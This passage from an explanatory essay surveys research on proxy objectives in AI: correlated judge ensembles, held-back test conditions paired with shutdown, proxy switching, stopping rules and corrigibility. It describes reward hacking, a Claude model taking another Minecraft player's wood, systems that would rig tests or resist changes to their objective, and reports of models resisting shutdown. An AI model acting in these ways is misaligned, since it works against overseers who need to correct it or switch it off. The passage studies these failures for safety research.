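Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

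They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge gives confident-sounding answers an extra point, the scores look exactly as they would if those answers really were a point better. Agreement between judges is therefore no evidence against a shared error, and someone has to check quality in another way to find one.

A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and the judges picked one answer per problem. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 7.5 percent of the problems and the average of five judges for 10 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A perfect judge would have picked correct answers for about 37 percent. None of the other ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average.

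An ensemble of judges can still fail with more training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to how confidently four language models, including itself, judged its solutions to be correct. The model's accuracy in mathematics improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

Even perfectly accurate proxies don't protect a feature that none of them measures. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, one proxy could measure revenue and engagement quality, and another revenue and diversity. The system could lower community well-being, which neither measures, and spread the freed resources over the other three features. Both proxies would rise, so using their average or the lower of the two wouldn't protect well-being. Neth concludes that a set of proxies doesn't completely solve the problem if some important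 features can't be measured.

### A written specification that relies on judgement

A document can mention things that nobody knows how to measure. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care, for example, includes paying attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

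The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the values often conflict. The document doesn't give them numerical weights. In one of its examples, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may mention that the user could regret it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. The document also tells models to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

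A document influences a model only through training or through the instructions the model receives. OpenAI said that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). If developers train a model by scoring its results against such a document, the score is again a proxy. Marklund and colleagues say that their theorem about catastrophe also applies to objectives derived from a written constitution, if those objectives are fixed and depend only on outcomes.

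### Holding back part of the goal

A long description of the goal can also serve as a test. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* borrows the idea from machine learning, where developers often hold back some of their data from training. A model that does well on its training data but badly on the rest has learned quirks of the training data.

The post's main example is a machine that has to copy a strawberry exactly, down to the cells but not the molecules. The designers specify more conditions for the result than they think necessary, then divide them into two groups.

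| Conditions the machine plans for | Conditions held back as a test |
|---|---|
| The copy looks right from several angles | It has the right cells in the right places |
| Each 0.01 cubic millimetre has roughly the right chemistry | No step of the plan involves tiny machines that can copy themselves |
| The world outside the room is as it would have been anyway | Measurements outside the room, such as population and energy use, don't change |
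| The plan uses limited effort and looks fairly normal | |
| Laboratory tests give the expected results | |

Suppose the machine's best plan uses tiny self-copying machines to assemble the strawberry. The plan may meet every condition in the first column, but it fails the test, so the designers learn that their description has a loophole before anyone carries out the plan. A plan that passes conditions the machine wasn't optimising for is good evidence that the description is sound. Passing stops being evidence if the designers keep adjusting the description until a plan passes, because they are then optimising for the test as well.

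A commenter gave a real example of such a loophole. A Claude model asked to collect wood in the video game Minecraft took it from another player's house. A held-back condition about damage to buildings would have caught this.

A planner that knows about the test may treat it as one more obstacle. The post proposes making the goal depend on whether its description is correct. If it is, the system should pursue the goal, and otherwise it should shut down. To check the description, the system works out what it would do if it were pursuing only the first group of conditions, then tests that plan against the second group. The imagined planner must not know about the test. The post describes this assumption as essential and reasonable, since game-playing systems already simulate opponents.

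### Objections to the held-back test

One commenter argued that the test would also block inventive solutions. People want advanced AI to find plans they haven't thought of, and they call such a plan clever or a failure depending on whether they like the result. The post's author replied that there is a real difference between the two, because a bad plan exploits a gap between the description and what people want. If the test contains only things that people want, a good plan will pass however surprising it is.

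Some of the post's examples don't meet that standard. For a robot that makes coffee, the held-back conditions include making no loud noises and using the kettle in the kitchen. People want quiet for its own sake, but they mention the kettle only because they expect the robot to use it. A robot that found a better way to heat water would have to shut down. The commenter supported holding back conditions that people want for their own sake, as long as a shutdown leads someone to investigate how the description went wrong, and the author agreed.

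Another objection is that the system would have an incentive to rig the test. The commenter first thought that preventing this would require the system to believe, falsely, that it couldn't influence the result. The author answered that the system would know it could cheat but wouldn't want to, just as patients don't falsify a medical test when they need the result to decide what to do.

The commenter replied that patients want an accurate result because they care about their health. The system would need to care about what people really want, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. The commenter also argued that a system that values one plan at 5, a better plan at 8 and shutdown at 6 has a reason to make the first plan fail the test and the second one pass. Changing the value of shutdown doesn't help, because shutdown can't be exactly as good as both plans. The commenter would rather train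 systems to have no preference between outcomes where the plan passes and outcomes where it fails.

The author thought this unnatural and argued that the system would want to know the true result, because its goal depends on it. This works only if the system tries to discover the result, as it would a fact about the past, rather than bring it about. The author admits that building this into an advanced system could be very difficult, and suggests valuing shutdown more than success as a precaution. A system that does rig the test will then rig it to shut itself down, which is safe but means the system never does its job.

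### Changing the proxy as it fails

People can also expect the proxy to fail and plan to replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out an ideal version of this plan, which Neth analyses. They define a feature's sensitivity as how much true utility changes when the feature uses slightly more of the budget. The proxy covers only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system holds all the others constant. After each round of trading between the covered features, people choose the proxy again.

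The table applies this to the recommendation system, where true utility is the sum of the four features and the sum of their squares is at most 100. Here a feature's sensitivity is highest when its value is lowest.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| After trading revenue for well-being | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
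| After trading revenue for engagement | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.8 |
| After trading well-being for diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy ignores half of what matters, but together they lead to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the method works in general if the compactness condition holds.

Neth objects that it requires people to measure almost everything. People may need to add any feature to the proxy at some point, so every feature must be measurable. Calculating sensitivities requires measuring true utility, and holding a feature constant requires knowing its value. If people could do all this, they would hardly need a proxy. In the example, well-being needs attention first, but the designers left it out because it was too hard to measure.

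The system must also allow people to change its objective. Neth doesn't discuss whether a system would let people change its proxy, but the difficulty is similar to getting a system to let people switch it off. A system that maximises revenue can expect less revenue once its objective includes well-being, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is that people let the system optimise the best proxy they have, stop it when things start to get worse, look for a better proxy and begin again. This requires less measurement because they only need to know whether the world is getting better or worse. They don't have to measure every feature or know how good the world is. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't require even knowing whether things are improving, but it requires a limit on how far the proxy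 can differ from the true goal.

The method doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since things may get worse immediately. It also depends on people noticing quickly when things get worse. In Neth's two-feature world, the system that starts at (3, 3) improves matters at first, then does harm with each unit of beauty it gives up. If people notice the first fall at once, they stop at a true value of 6.00, no worse than where they started, but if they notice it one step late, they stop at 5.17.

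Neth notes that the effects of optimising a proxy may take time to appear and their cause may be unclear. A natural disaster could make things worse while an AI system is helping, leading people to stop it by mistake. Good luck elsewhere could also hide damage the system is doing.

This method works only if the system lets people switch it off. Neth says there is some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks making systems accept shutdown is probably easier than constructing the best proxy for every state of the world.

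Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build the stopping into the agent. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the designers make it treat a very large loss as possible. Once the agent has earned high rewards for a while, it has a lot to lose. Suppose a familiar plan earns 0.9, and a new scheme would probably earn 1 but, by the agent's estimate, has a 1 percent chance of yielding −100. The new scheme is worth about −0.01, so the agent rejects it. If the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

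Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well, on average, as its best mentor, while asking for guidance less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own optimising won't bring about any event with a simple enough description before a mentor has. This means people don't have to notice harm in time, though they still need a safe mentor. The second guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones, so it also rules out some inventive solutions.

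### Continuing to learn what people want

The system could also keep learning people's preferences while it works. Neth doubts that this is any easier than constructing a proxy. Under the usual assumptions of decision theory, knowing someone's preferences is equivalent to knowing their utility function, so a system that learns them imperfectly still has only a proxy. Requiring a system's preferences to be consistent doesn't help much either, because a perfectly consistent system could still kill everyone.

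Continual learning has one advantage over an objective fixed in advance. In the simplified version of Marklund and colleagues' proof, designers have to identify a safe outcome in nearly all of 100 groups. If the system could ask them after learning which group was possible, they would have to identify one only for that group. This would work only if the system asked before acting and people could recognise a safe outcome.

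So people don't need to measure true utility, but their choices and answers must reveal what they want. The system must also keep accepting correction. Russell's proposal gives it a reason to do so, because a system uncertain about its objective can learn from a person's attempt to stop it.

That reason weakens as the system becomes more confident. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Letting a person block the plan if it is harmful is worth 6. Now suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the plan is good and believes the person wrongly blocks 5 percent of good plans. Going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring only about 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring the person. If its confidence is misplaced, this is when people most need to stop it.

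Designers might try to teach a robot directly to accept shutdown, using examples of what people prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains that this is difficult because whether the robot should be on depends on what the person wants at the time. If people want it on in 95 of 100 examples, and the learning method gives "being on" a single value, the robot learns that being on is better, even when someone is trying to turn it off. The paper proposes that the robot instead compare options first by whether they respect the person's wish about shutdown, and consider usefulness only to break ties. The drawback is that when the robot is uncertain, even a tiny difference in the chance of respecting that wish outweighs any amount of usefulness.
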